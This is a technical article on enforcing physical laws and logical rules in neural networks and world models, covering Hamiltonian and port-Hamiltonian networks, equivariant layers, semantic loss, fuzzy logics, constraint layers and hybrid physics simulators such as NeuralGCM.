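The network outputs a single number, H, and automatic differentiation supplies the two derivatives. Training adjusts the network until these match the observed rates of change, so nobody has to measure the energy. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The terms cancel for any H, even an untrained network's. For a mass on a frictionless spring, with unit mass and stiffness, H is (q² + p²)/2. Then q changes at rate p and p changes at rate −q, so the state moves in a circle on which H stays constant. An ordinary network that predicts the rates directly gets them slightly wrong, so the predicted path spirals inwards or outwards.

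Greydanus and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 25 short, noisy paths of the spring. The two fitted the individual data points about equally well, but only the Hamiltonian network kept the energy nearly constant over a long prediction. In a test with two bodies orbiting each other, the ordinary network's predicted path had completely diverged from the true one after one orbit, while the Hamiltonian network's had only a small error.

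Momentum is often harder to observe than velocity. Lagrangian networks don't need it because they learn a function L(q, v) of position q and velocity v, normally the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The Euler–Lagrange equation, d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q, then determines the acceleration.

However, exact conservation may not be why these networks work. They conserve the learned H, which can differ from the true energy. Training fits only the slopes of H, and two functions with similar slopes can still have very different values. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compared Hamiltonian networks with ordinary networks that predict rates of change. Among models that predicted paths equally accurately, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better. The energy error grew over time in both kinds.

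Gruver and colleagues trace most of the advantage to a simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity and only the acceleration needs learning. Building this assumption into an ordinary network closed most of the gap. Part of the gap remained for chains of pendulums described by joint angles, because the energy is simpler to learn than the motion in those systems. Lagrangian networks rely on the same assumptions, so the criticism probably applies to them too.

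Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) agree that Hamiltonian structure does not ensure an accurate energy function, because standard networks tend to miss the function's fine detail. Their paper, *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, splits the energy into smaller functions for the interactions between parts of the system. It reports long predictions that are more accurate than those of other structure-preserving models.

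### A pendulum with friction

A pendulum slows down as friction turns its energy into heat. A Hamiltonian network can't represent this, because its H stays constant regardless of the data. Greydanus and colleagues ran into this problem with recordings of a real pendulum and called it a "fundamental limitation". Sosanya and Greydanus (2022), in *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, measured the resulting error by comparing the energy along each model's predicted path with the true energy.

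| Mean squared energy error | Real pendulum | Simulated damped spring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.0012 | 0.0000060 |
| Hamiltonian network | 0.010 | 0.29 |
| Hamiltonian network with a friction term | 0.0011 | 0.0000036 |

On the pendulum, which had little friction, the Hamiltonian network's error in the instantaneous rates was about a quarter higher than the ordinary network's, but its energy error along the path was eight times as large. On the strongly damped spring, its energy error along the path was about 48,000 times as large as the ordinary network's. A wrong constraint can therefore add little error in a one-step test and still make a rollout very inaccurate. More data would not have helped, because no setting of the Hamiltonian network's parameters produces friction.

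The model with the friction term uses a second learned function for the energy loss and adds its effect to the Hamiltonian motion. It was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, but separating the friction lets researchers adjust it after training. Sosanya and Greydanus trained the model on a spring with one level of friction, then multiplied the friction part by a constant to predict the motion at levels that were not in the training data.

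Port-Hamiltonian models generalise this approach by adding external forces. A robot arm, for example, gains energy from its motors and loses it in its joints. If x is the state, ∇H is the vector of slopes of H, and u is the control input, the model is

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu

J moves energy between parts of the system, R removes it, and G determines where the control input acts. J must be skew-symmetric, so transposing it reverses its sign. R must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, so aᵀRa is never negative for any vector a. A network can meet both conditions by outputting unrestricted matrices K and M and setting J = K − Kᵀ and R = MMᵀ.

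*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) derives the energy balance. Multiplying the equation by ∇Hᵀ gives

dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu

The first term is zero because J is skew-symmetric. The second can only remove energy, and the third is the power the control input supplies. For the spring with friction coefficient c and an applied force u, the balance is dH/dt = −cp² + pu. If c is 0.1 and p is 2, friction removes 0.4 units of energy per second, and a force of 0.2 in the direction of motion replaces it. In a world model, u can represent the agent's action. With no friction and no input, the model becomes an ordinary Hamiltonian one, as *Dissipative SymODEN* (2020) notes.

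This form guarantees only that the stored energy cannot rise without an input, which is a weaker guarantee but is true more often. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) uses this property to show that any strict minimum of H is a stable resting point. The model still has to learn the amount of friction from data, and its energy balance doesn't track where the lost energy goes. *Port-metriplectic neural networks* (2022) makes the related criticism that port-Hamiltonian models do not automatically obey the laws of thermodynamics.

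The learned parts may not match real quantities either. According to *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026), data without momentum measurements can leave the scale of the Hamiltonian undetermined. In a frictionless system, for example, doubling both the mass and the potential energy leaves the acceleration unchanged, so data on positions and velocities cannot distinguish the original model from one with twice the energy.

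### A layer that respects rotation

Standard layers generally break rotational symmetry. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, so to preserve the symmetry it would also have to leave the vector unchanged after a 180-degree rotation to (−1, −1). Instead, it maps (−1, −1) to (0, 0).

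An equivariant layer combines its inputs only in ways that preserve the symmetry. Suppose object i is at position xᵢ. A simple layer computes a vector for each object from its position relative to the others:

fᵢ = Σⱼ φ(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here φ is an ordinary network that takes a distance and returns a number. A rotation R changes each relative position to R(xᵢ − xⱼ) but doesn't change the distance, so φ returns the same number. R then factors out of the sum, and the new output is Rfᵢ. Shifting every object by the same amount doesn't change the output, because the formula uses only relative positions.

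For instance, if one object is at (0, 0), another is at (3, 4), and φ(5) is 0.2, the output for the first object is (−0.6, −0.8). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the second object to (−4, 3), and the output becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is the original output after the same quarter turn. This works for any φ, so the symmetry doesn't depend on training. Lippmann and Hamprecht emphasise that it holds even for inputs far from the training data.

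This layer is too restrictive for many tasks. With only two objects, it can't produce a force at right angles to the line between them. More capable architectures carry vectors and more complex geometric quantities from layer to layer. Another approach rotates each input to a standard orientation, runs an ordinary network, and rotates the result back.

The layer also treats all directions alike. Near the ground, gravity makes down different from sideways, so a model of falling objects needs the direction of gravity as an additional input vector. Without it, the layer would enforce a symmetry that the scene does not have, just as a model that conserves energy would be wrong for a pendulum with friction.

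### Where the guarantee stops

Hamilton's equations conserve energy in continuous time, but a computer advances in steps. The simplest method multiplies the current rates of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. For the frictionless spring with steps of 0.1, this increases the energy by 1 per cent per step. After 100 steps, the energy is 2.7 times its starting value, even though the Hamiltonian is correct. Greydanus and colleagues used a more accurate method with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹. Symplectic integrators, which preserve the geometric structure of Hamiltonian motion, are more stable over long periods. A better integrator does not correct an error in the Hamiltonian, though. Gruver and colleagues found energy errors much larger than their solver's numerical error.

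A built-in rule also protects only the quantity it constrains. Enforcing conservation in the climate network reduced the error in a column's total heating, but not in rainfall or in the separate processes that contribute to the heating. Beucler and colleagues caution that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions in a warmer climate.

World models that work from images represent state with latent variables, which are numbers the network learns to compute from the images. Mao and Ruchkin (2024), in *Towards Physically Interpretable World Models*, describe such variables as "abstract numbers with limited physical meaning". A Hamiltonian network could therefore conserve some function of them perfectly while the pendulum in the decoded video gained speed. When Greydanus and colleagues modelled a pendulum from images, they used two latent variables and added a penalty that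 pushed the second to behave like the rate of change of the first.

Mao and Ruchkin connect the latent variables to physical quantities more directly. Their model estimates physical states such as position and velocity from a compressed image, then predicts how they change using equations whose form is known but whose parameters, such as mass, it must learn. The training labels are ranges rather than exact values, typically covering 1 to 10 per cent of the possible states. In tests on a balancing pole, a lunar lander and a racing car, the model predicted physical states more accurately than purely data-driven predictors. However, the mapping from image to state is also learned and has no guarantee of accuracy, so errors in the estimated state can make the predictions wrong even when the equations are right.

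## Enforcing logical rules

Projection works for litres and temperatures because a prediction can move towards the permitted values in small steps, but the statements in a logical rule are either true or false. Suppose exactly one of three labels must be true, and a network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. An ordinary check counts every probability above 0.5 as true, so it finds one true label and accepts the prediction. Raising the second probability to 0.4 doesn't change the result, but raising it above 0.5 makes the prediction a violation. Gradient descent can't use this check because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

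Training needs a substitute for a rule's true-or-false value that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes a differentiable logic as a language for writing rules together with a translation of each rule into a loss function. Some translations compute the probability that the rule holds, while others replace "and", "or" and "implies" with arithmetic.

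### The probability that a rule holds

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, took the probabilistic route. They treat each output as the probability of an independent event and define

semantic loss = −log P(the rule holds)

In the example, the rule holds in three cases:

- Only the first label is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- Only the second label is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
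- Only the third label is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

These add up to 0.488, so the loss is −log 0.488 = 0.717, using natural logarithms. Raising the first probability by 0.01 raises the probability that the rule holds by 0.0018, while the same increase in the second or third lowers it by 0.0024 or 0.0026, respectively. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards (1, 0, 0) without using the correct label. This lets a network learn from unlabelled examples, but if the third label is correct, the loss reinforces the network's mistake.

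On a standard set of handwritten digits with 100 labelled images, semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. Much of this gain comes from making the network's predictions more confident, since a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3 per cent. With every image labelled, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.34 against 99.36 per cent). Xu and colleagues note that the simpler penalty does not obviously extend to more complicated rules, whereas semantic loss works for any rule in propositional logic, the logic of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

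Two formulas with the same meaning always have the same semantic loss, because a formula affects the loss only by determining which assignments of true or false to the labels satisfy it.

The independence assumption causes a problem when the evidence is ambiguous. If an item is equally likely to belong to the first or second class, the correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Independent draws from these satisfy the rule only half the time, so the loss is 0.693, and training pushes the network to pick one class even though the evidence favors neither.

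### Replacing logic with arithmetic

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the product version, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. "If a then c" means "not a, or c", so it becomes 1 − a + ac. The model is then trained to raise the truth value of the whole formula.

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) uses this approach with neural networks that output the truth values of basic statements, such as "this loan application was approved". *LTNtorch* (2024), a software version, offers a choice of three fuzzy logics. A rule about all cases becomes a kind of average, for which *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula

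truth of "for all" = 1 − (average of (1 − u)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where u is the rule's truth value in each case. If the rule is fully true in two cases and 0.4 true in a third, the result is 0.8 when p is 1 and 0.65 when p is 2. A larger p gives the worst cases more weight.

DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics") instead measures how much a statement is violated, so zero means true. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 adds the violations of statements joined by "and" and multiplies the violations of those joined by "or". Multiplication works for "or" because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero.

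These translations take little compute, but they can give different results for equivalent formulas. If the network gives the premise of the rule "if the latch holds, the drawer stays shut" a truth value of 0.6 and the conclusion 0.5, the product version makes the rule 0.7 true. The rule's truth value has a slope of 0.6 for raising the conclusion and 0.5 for lowering the premise, so training raises the conclusion more than it lowers the premise.

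We can also write the rule as "the latch does not hold, or it holds and the drawer stays shut". The two wordings are equivalent when each statement is either true or false, but the arithmetic for the longer one simplifies to 1 − a + a²c, which is 0.58. The slopes are now 0.36 for the conclusion and 0.4 for the premise, so training changes the premise more. Semantic loss avoids this problem because it uses the probability that the rule holds, which is 0.7 under either wording.

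The discrepancy can span the full range from 0 to 1. Łukasiewicz logic, another common fuzzy logic, defines "a and b" as max(a + b − 1, 0) and "a or b" as min(a + b, 1). For the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the formula "at least one label is true, and no two are both true" has a truth value of 1, while the equivalent formula "only the first is true, or only the second, or only the third" has a truth value of 0. The first formula has a truth value of 1 for any three probabilities that add up to 1, so a network with such outputs learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the exactly-one rule and got no useful training signal from either. However, one of the encodings, as printed in their appendix, requires exactly two true labels, so this may not have been a fair test.

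### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

The choice of arithmetic for "implies" also affects what a network learns. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compared five versions on handwritten digits, with labels for 1 per cent of the training images. The rules included "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". A network trained on the labels alone was 95.0 per cent accurate. The slopes in the table are for the drawer example, with the premise a at 0.6 and the conclusion c at 0.5.

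| Version of "if a then c" | Formula | Slope for raising the conclusion | Slope for lowering the premise | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 | 1 | 97.0% |
| Reichenbach (the product version above) | 1 − a + ac | 0.6 | 0.5 | 96.9% |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 1 | 0 | 96.1% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1.67 | 1.39 | 94.0% |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 | 0 | 90.6% |

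Two versions did worse than using no rules at all. Gödel's version never lowers the premise's truth value. If the premise is 0.1 true and the conclusion is completely false, it still raises the conclusion at full strength, even though both are most likely false. More generally, an operator based on a minimum or maximum changes at most one input at a time, which *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) identifies as a source of inefficiency.

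Lowering the premise's truth value is often the right correction. If a network labels a bird a white raven, "raven" is more likely to be wrong than "white". With the Reichenbach version, 92 per cent of the total gradient went to lowering premises, and 99 per cent of that was in the correct direction.

Training also wrongly lowers the values of true premises. Under the Reichenbach version, small gradient steps from a premise of 0.6 and a conclusion of 0.5 lower the premise to 0.33 and raise the conclusion to 1. Starting from 0.5 and 0.4, they lower the premise to 0 and raise the conclusion only to 0.67. Both runs fully satisfy the rule, but in the second the network has learned only that the latch does not hold.

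In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use digits to show how a network can satisfy an if-then rule by making its premise false. They removed the labels from every image of a six and supplied the rule "if the image looks like a nine when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a six". DL2 satisfied the rule by discouraging the network from classifying any rotated image as a nine, including rotated sixes. Semantic loss has the same weakness, because a false premise makes the implication certain to hold. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) finds such shortcuts particularly harmful when labels are scarce and the rules provide most of the supervision, which is when rules should be most useful. It separately treats the case where a network satisfies a rule but attaches the wrong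 meanings to its labels.

Li and colleagues rewrite the implication "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q" and give each half a weight that training adjusts for each image. For images of sixes, training shifted weight from "not P" to Q, and accuracy reached 98.8 per cent, comparable to the accuracy from training with all the labels.

### A layer that excludes violations

Like other penalties, these losses come without a guarantee. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's final layer with one that gives violating assignments a probability of zero:

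p(y | x) = q(y | x) c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's own probability for assignment y given input x. The factor c is 1 if the assignment satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Dividing by Z, the total probability of the permitted assignments, makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, Z is 0.488, and semantic loss takes the logarithm of this same number. Dividing the probabilities of the three permitted cases by 0.488 gives 0.689, 0.197 and 0.115, and every other assignment gets zero. For the ambiguous item with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the layer assigns one half to each of the first two labels, so the network can represent uncertainty between them without risking a violation.

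As with projection, developers can train the network with the layer in place, in this case by maximising the probability of the correct assignment. The layer also works with versions of q that represent correlations between labels, for instance by mixing several independent predictions. But unlike semantic loss, it doesn't let the network learn from the rule on unlabelled examples, because every output already satisfies the rule.

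### Why exact counting can become intractable

Semantic loss and the layer both need the total probability of the permitted assignments. Three labels have 8 assignments, but 100 labels have more than 10³⁰, so listing every assignment soon becomes impossible. Software instead compiles the rule into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results.

The probability that exactly one label is true can be computed with two running totals, the probability that no label so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. After the first label, these are 0.4 and 0.6. After the second, they are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After the third, the probability of exactly one is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.488, as before. Each extra label adds the same amount of work, whereas the work in the case-by-case formula grows with the square of the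 number of labels.

Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication reliably gives the correct probability only when the options joined by "or" exclude one another and the parts joined by "and" have no variables in common. For example, if A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, adding their probabilities gives "A or B" a probability of 1, when the correct value is 0.75. The compiler has to rewrite the formula as "A, or B without A", which gives 0.5 + 0.25.

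For some rules, every circuit of this kind is enormous. Computing semantic loss is hard in general because it can be used to count the assignments that satisfy a rule. If every probability is set to 0.5, all assignments are equally likely, so multiplying the probability that the rule holds by the total number of assignments gives the number that satisfy it. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for all rules.

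Xu and colleagues note that compilation is efficient for rules of bounded treewidth, which roughly means that the variables form small groups with little overlap. Training can then reuse the compiled circuit for every example, and each use takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But the circuit can be large enough to cause problems. Ahmed and colleagues put its size at 10¹⁰ for a rule about paths on a 12 × 12 map. Fuzzy logic avoids the counting problem by changing the meaning of the logic, as *logLTN* (2023) acknowledges.

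### The same rules as a penalty and as a layer

Ahmed and colleagues compared soft and hard enforcement, using the same underlying network for both within each task. The grid task is to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. In the sushi task, the network is given a person's ranking of six types of sushi and must predict their ranking of four others. The map task is to find the minimum-weight route across terrain from the game Warcraft II. The rules require a connected path or a complete ranking, but don't specify which path or ranking is correct.

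| Version | Grid: correct | Grid: violations | Sushi: correct | Sushi: violations | Map: correct | Map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.6% | 93.0% | 1.0% | 97.3% | 55.0% | 43.1% |
| Semantic loss | 28.5% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 30.2% | 59.4% | 38.8% |
| Semantic loss plus an entropy term | 30.1% | 8.4% | 18.2% | 4.0% | – | – |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% | 78.2% | 0% |

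Here the hard constraint eliminated violations and improved accuracy. On the map, the network without the rule classified 97.7 per cent of individual squares correctly, but 43 per cent of its routes were invalid because one wrong square can break a route. The layer enforcing the rule classified slightly fewer squares correctly (96.3 per cent) but produced many more correct routes.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of strict enforcement, because the layer can represent correlations that the versions with a penalty cannot. The results for penalties also depend on the implementation. In their original experiments, Xu and colleagues reported violation rates of 30.1 per cent on the grid task and 44.7 per cent on the sushi task, both higher than the rates in the table. Even with the layer, more than 60 per cent of the grid paths and nearly 80 per cent of the sushi rankings were valid but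 wrong.

All of these rules were correct, but an incorrect one could make the right answer impossible. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by having language models translate written descriptions into rules for such layers. With its best settings, the largest of the three models tested this way got 16 of 18 rules exactly right. A smaller model wrote one rule that permitted only 2 per cent of the valid assignments, and the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.70.

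That drop is hard to interpret, because layers with a correct rule for the same task also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the reference version. A rule for the Warcraft task that permitted 75 per cent too many assignments lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.03. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that a network can learn from data to avoid the extra assignments, at least on inputs like those it trained on. A permissive rule is therefore probably safer when the exact rule is uncertain.

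### Language models and world models

These methods are harder to apply to language models, because many important rules relate the meanings of several answers. If a model answers that all the drawers in a cabinet are locked, it should also answer that the top drawer is locked. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes losses over sets of related answers, for relations such as equivalence and logical entailment. According to the paper, these losses need to be combined with an ordinary loss based on correct answers, because consistency alone has trivial solutions. For example, a model that answers "no" to every question satisfies every rule of the form "if yes to this, then yes to that". The paper also lists the option of projecting the model's probability distribution onto the closest one that satisfies the constraints.

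A logical loss may also help prevent model collapse during fine-tuning. *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes models that become extremely biased towards particular predictions when fine-tuned on questions about cause and effect. It adds a semantic loss based on the structure of the causal graph and varies its weight during training.

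World models suit exact logical inference better when their states consist of a limited number of facts. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) modifies DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising inside its own world model. Where DreamerV3 uses networks to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, the modified version calculates the exact probability that a logical formula holds. If the reward requires the agent to be at the goal with the door closed, and these conditions have independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of a reward is 0.72. The model still has to learn the probabilities that go into the calculation. A formula about the current state can't express rewards that depend on the order of events, so these need something more, such as an automaton that tracks progress.

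*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses short programs as rules to score candidate next states. One rule for a crafting game checks that moving items between slots leaves the right quantity in each. It gives −1 for a clear violation and scores closer to zero when the case is uncertain. The final score is a weighted combination of many rules' scores, so a violation lowers a candidate's score but doesn't necessarily exclude it.

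*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzy rules to train a network that converts an image of a grid-based game into truth values for facts such as "the agent is in this square". Known rules with no learned parameters then predict the next state. Training uses these rules and a few labels for each playthrough, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, but no labels for individual squares.

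Under one rule, if the agent moves right but stays in the same square, the next square must be a wall. The network could satisfy this by never detecting an agent, so training holds the premise fixed and adjusts only the conclusion. This seems to conflict with the digit experiments, where the implication that never lowered its premise did worst. A likely explanation is that the game network also learns the agent's position from other parts of the loss, including one that compares the predicted next state with the next image.

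Andreoni and colleagues report that, on two games, their model recognised facts much more accurately than a purely neural world model and a neurosymbolic alternative, and planned more reliably in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Their method assumes that the game has no randomness, that the image shows everything relevant, and that the supplied rules fully determine what happens next.

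## Keeping known rules as explicit code and learning the rest

In the grid games that Andreoni and colleagues studied, the supplied rules determine everything that happens next, and the network only has to read the image. Few systems are that well understood. An engineer can write down how a robot arm's links move under a given torque, but usually not how much friction its joints have. People who favour hybrid models would run the equations as ordinary code and train a network to predict only the friction.

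Proponents of keeping known rules as code argue that training a network to imitate a known equation uses data to approximate something already available exactly, and that the approximation gets worse outside the training range. Code for the equation works the same way wherever its assumptions hold, and an engineer can change the mass of a link without retraining anything. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* puts data ahead of structure, but it concedes that the events that matter most, such as rare faults, may never appear in a training set, which supports combining coded rules with learning.

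### Learning what the simulator leaves out

The simplest hybrid adds a learned correction, or residual, to the simulator's prediction:

next state = simulator(state, action) + correction(state, action)

A horizontal arm with one joint has an inertia of 0.5 kg m² and is turning at 1 radian per second. The motor applies a torque of 2 newton metres for a tenth of a second. The simulator ignores friction, so it calculates an acceleration of 2/0.5 = 4 rad/s² and predicts a final speed of 1.4 rad/s. The measured speed is 1.3 rad/s, so the correction should be −0.1 rad/s. The network learns from many such gaps how the correction depends on the state and the action.

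The learned part can also go inside the equation:

acceleration = (motor torque − learned friction torque) / inertia

A friction torque of 0.5 gives an acceleration of 3 and a speed of 1.3, so both versions fit the measurement. Their predictions differ when the arm picks up a load that doubles its inertia. If the friction stays the same, the true acceleration is 1.5 and the speed is 1.15. Once someone updates the inertia in the code, the version with a friction torque correctly predicts 1.15, but the version that corrects the next state predicts 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, because it has learned friction's effect on the speed of an unloaded arm.

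Spotorno and colleagues put the unknown part inside the equations. In their damped spring example, the code contains the spring force and the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, and the network supplies only the damping force. Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the advantage of Hamiltonian networks to that same rule.

If sensors record the speed at every step, software can calculate the friction torque from each gap and fit the network to it directly. When some of the state is hidden, training needs a differentiable simulator, one that software can compute gradients through. Training runs the hybrid for many steps and compares the result with the available measurements. Automatic differentiation then traces the error back through every simulator step to the network's parameters. For the unloaded arm, an extra 0.1 newton metres of friction in the first step lowers the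 next speed by 0.02 and changes every later position, and the gradient adds up these effects.

Spotorno and colleagues tested this approach on lithium-ion batteries, using data that included the current, temperature and voltage but not the charge inside the electrodes. They kept the known electrochemistry as code and used two small networks to learn one complicated voltage term. Their model's voltage predictions had 66 per cent less error than those of the next-best model, a physics-informed network. A version with 68 learned parameters also beat a network with about 10,000 parameters that had to learn all the dynamics. The comparison probably overstates their model's advantage, because every model received unscaled data and, as the researchers acknowledge, ordinary networks benefit from scaled inputs.

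The benefit depends on how much of the behaviour the code covers. Researchers compared a physics-informed network with a hybrid that also used projection on six simulated systems. The hybrid was clearly better only on a robot arm, where the code contained the complete equations, leaving nothing to learn. For a mass on a spring, the code contained only the relation between position and velocity, and the network had to learn the entire force. With more data, the physics-informed network's error fell by 94 per cent while the hybrid's rose. The physics-informed network also did better on two other systems.

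### When the correction breaks the rules

The simulator's guarantees no longer hold if the learned correction is unrestricted. Rigid-body equations don't create energy, but a network can output a "friction" torque that points in the direction of motion. If the joint turns at 2 radians per second and the network outputs 0.1 newton metres in the same direction, the simulated arm gains 0.2 joules per second. Over a long rollout, the arm could speed up with its motor switched off.

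One remedy is to let the network output any real number z and compute the friction torque as −eᶻ × velocity. The coefficient eᶻ is always positive, so friction can only remove energy, as in the port-Hamiltonian models described earlier. But this formula gives zero friction at rest, so a gentle push would make the simulated joint creep forwards where a real one would stick. The designer has to know enough about the missing physics to choose a formula that can represent it.

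Limiting the size of the network's correction takes less knowledge. If the network adds 0.2 × tanh(z) to the simulator's speed, the predicted speed can never differ from the simulator's by more than 0.2. This limits how much the network can worsen a prediction on unfamiliar inputs, although small violations can still add up over a rollout.

A third option is to project the state back onto the constraint after every step. In Spotorno and colleagues' tests on a rotating rigid body, the unrestricted hybrid had a prediction error of 0.024 and an average constraint violation of 0.495. Adding a penalty hardly reduced the violation and raised the error to 0.090. With projection the error was 0.019, and the faster of their two projection methods typically reduced violations to about 10⁻⁷. They warn that projecting onto an incorrect constraint can do more harm than running slightly incorrect equations.

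### A fluid solver with learned clouds

The atmosphere is a much larger test of this approach. The equations for airflow are well known, but the grid cells of a global model can be more than 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent individual clouds. Conventional climate models use hand-tuned formulas to approximate processes smaller than a cell. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which replaces these formulas with a neural network.

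NeuralGCM's solver computes large-scale winds, temperature, pressure and moisture on a rotating planet. Its neural network takes one vertical column of air at a time and estimates the rates of change due to clouds, radiation, rain and other small-scale processes. The solver combines these with its own rates to advance the whole atmosphere. Most earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then inserted it into a finished climate model, which often led to instability or drift. Kochkov and colleagues trained theirs through the solver, on forecasts that lengthened during training from 6 hours to as long as 5 days. The training target was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model.

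For forecasts of 1 to 15 days, the version that produces a range of possible outcomes had lower errors than the leading European forecasting system on almost all variables. In simulations of 2020, the error in global mean temperature was 0.16 degrees, compared with 0.45 degrees when using the average of past years. One simulation produced 83 tropical cyclones in a year, close to the 86 in ERA5. In 40-year runs, the model reproduced the observed warming trend with smaller regional temperature errors than 22 conventional models. But the researchers supplied the observed sea temperatures, which account for much of the trend, and analysed only the runs that finished.

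Many didn't finish, and later work concentrated on stability. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, trained a new version partly on satellite measurements of rain. The main network now also predicts changes in surface pressure, which made long runs much more stable. A smaller network predicts rainfall, with negative values set to zero, and the code calculates evaporation from the change in the column's water. This is the completion method from the section on building constraints in. The choice of which quantity to compute matters because an alternative version, which predicts evaporation and computes rainfall, can produce negative rainfall.

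The average error in rainfall was 0.45 millimetres per day, compared with 0.74 for 37 conventional models. Nearly all of the long runs were stable, but the researchers had trained several copies from different random starting points and kept the most stable one.

*A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the models independently, using sea temperatures from a different dataset, and got much worse results for the newer versions.

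| Test | Version | Runs that stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Kochkov and colleagues, 2 years | Original | 35 of 37 |
| Kochkov and colleagues, 40 years | Original, coarser grid | 22 of 37 |
| Yuval and colleagues, 20 years | Predicts rain | 37 of 37 |
| Yuval and colleagues, 22 years | Predicts rain | 731 of 732 |
| Pallotta and colleagues, to the end of 2014 | Original, with fixed average pressure | All 10 |
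| Pallotta and colleagues, to the end of 2014 | Predicts evaporation | 3 |
| Pallotta and colleagues, to the end of 2014 | Predicts rain | 0 |

The different sea temperatures may explain part of the gap, and the independent runs probably covered more years. The original model was stable in this test because Pallotta and colleagues applied a correction from its developers that fixes the global average of the logarithm of surface pressure. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air above, so this correction keeps the total mass of the atmosphere roughly constant. The hybrid therefore needed a hard constraint in addition to its fluid solver. ACE2, a learned emulator with no solver, also stayed stable, but it has built-in corrections that conserve dry air and moisture.

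Warmer climates are harder to simulate. When Kochkov and colleagues raised the sea temperature, the response was broadly realistic at 1 and 2 degrees but not at 4, and the simulated climate drifted. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the newer rain-trained model, a fixed average pressure and several runs per scenario. Even at 4 degrees, global temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in conventional models, although the warming at high altitude and the circulation of the stratosphere differed. Nobody can check either kind of model against observations of such a climate. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) also points out that NeuralGCM does not include greenhouse gases or aerosols, so it cannot simulate their direct effects on the air.

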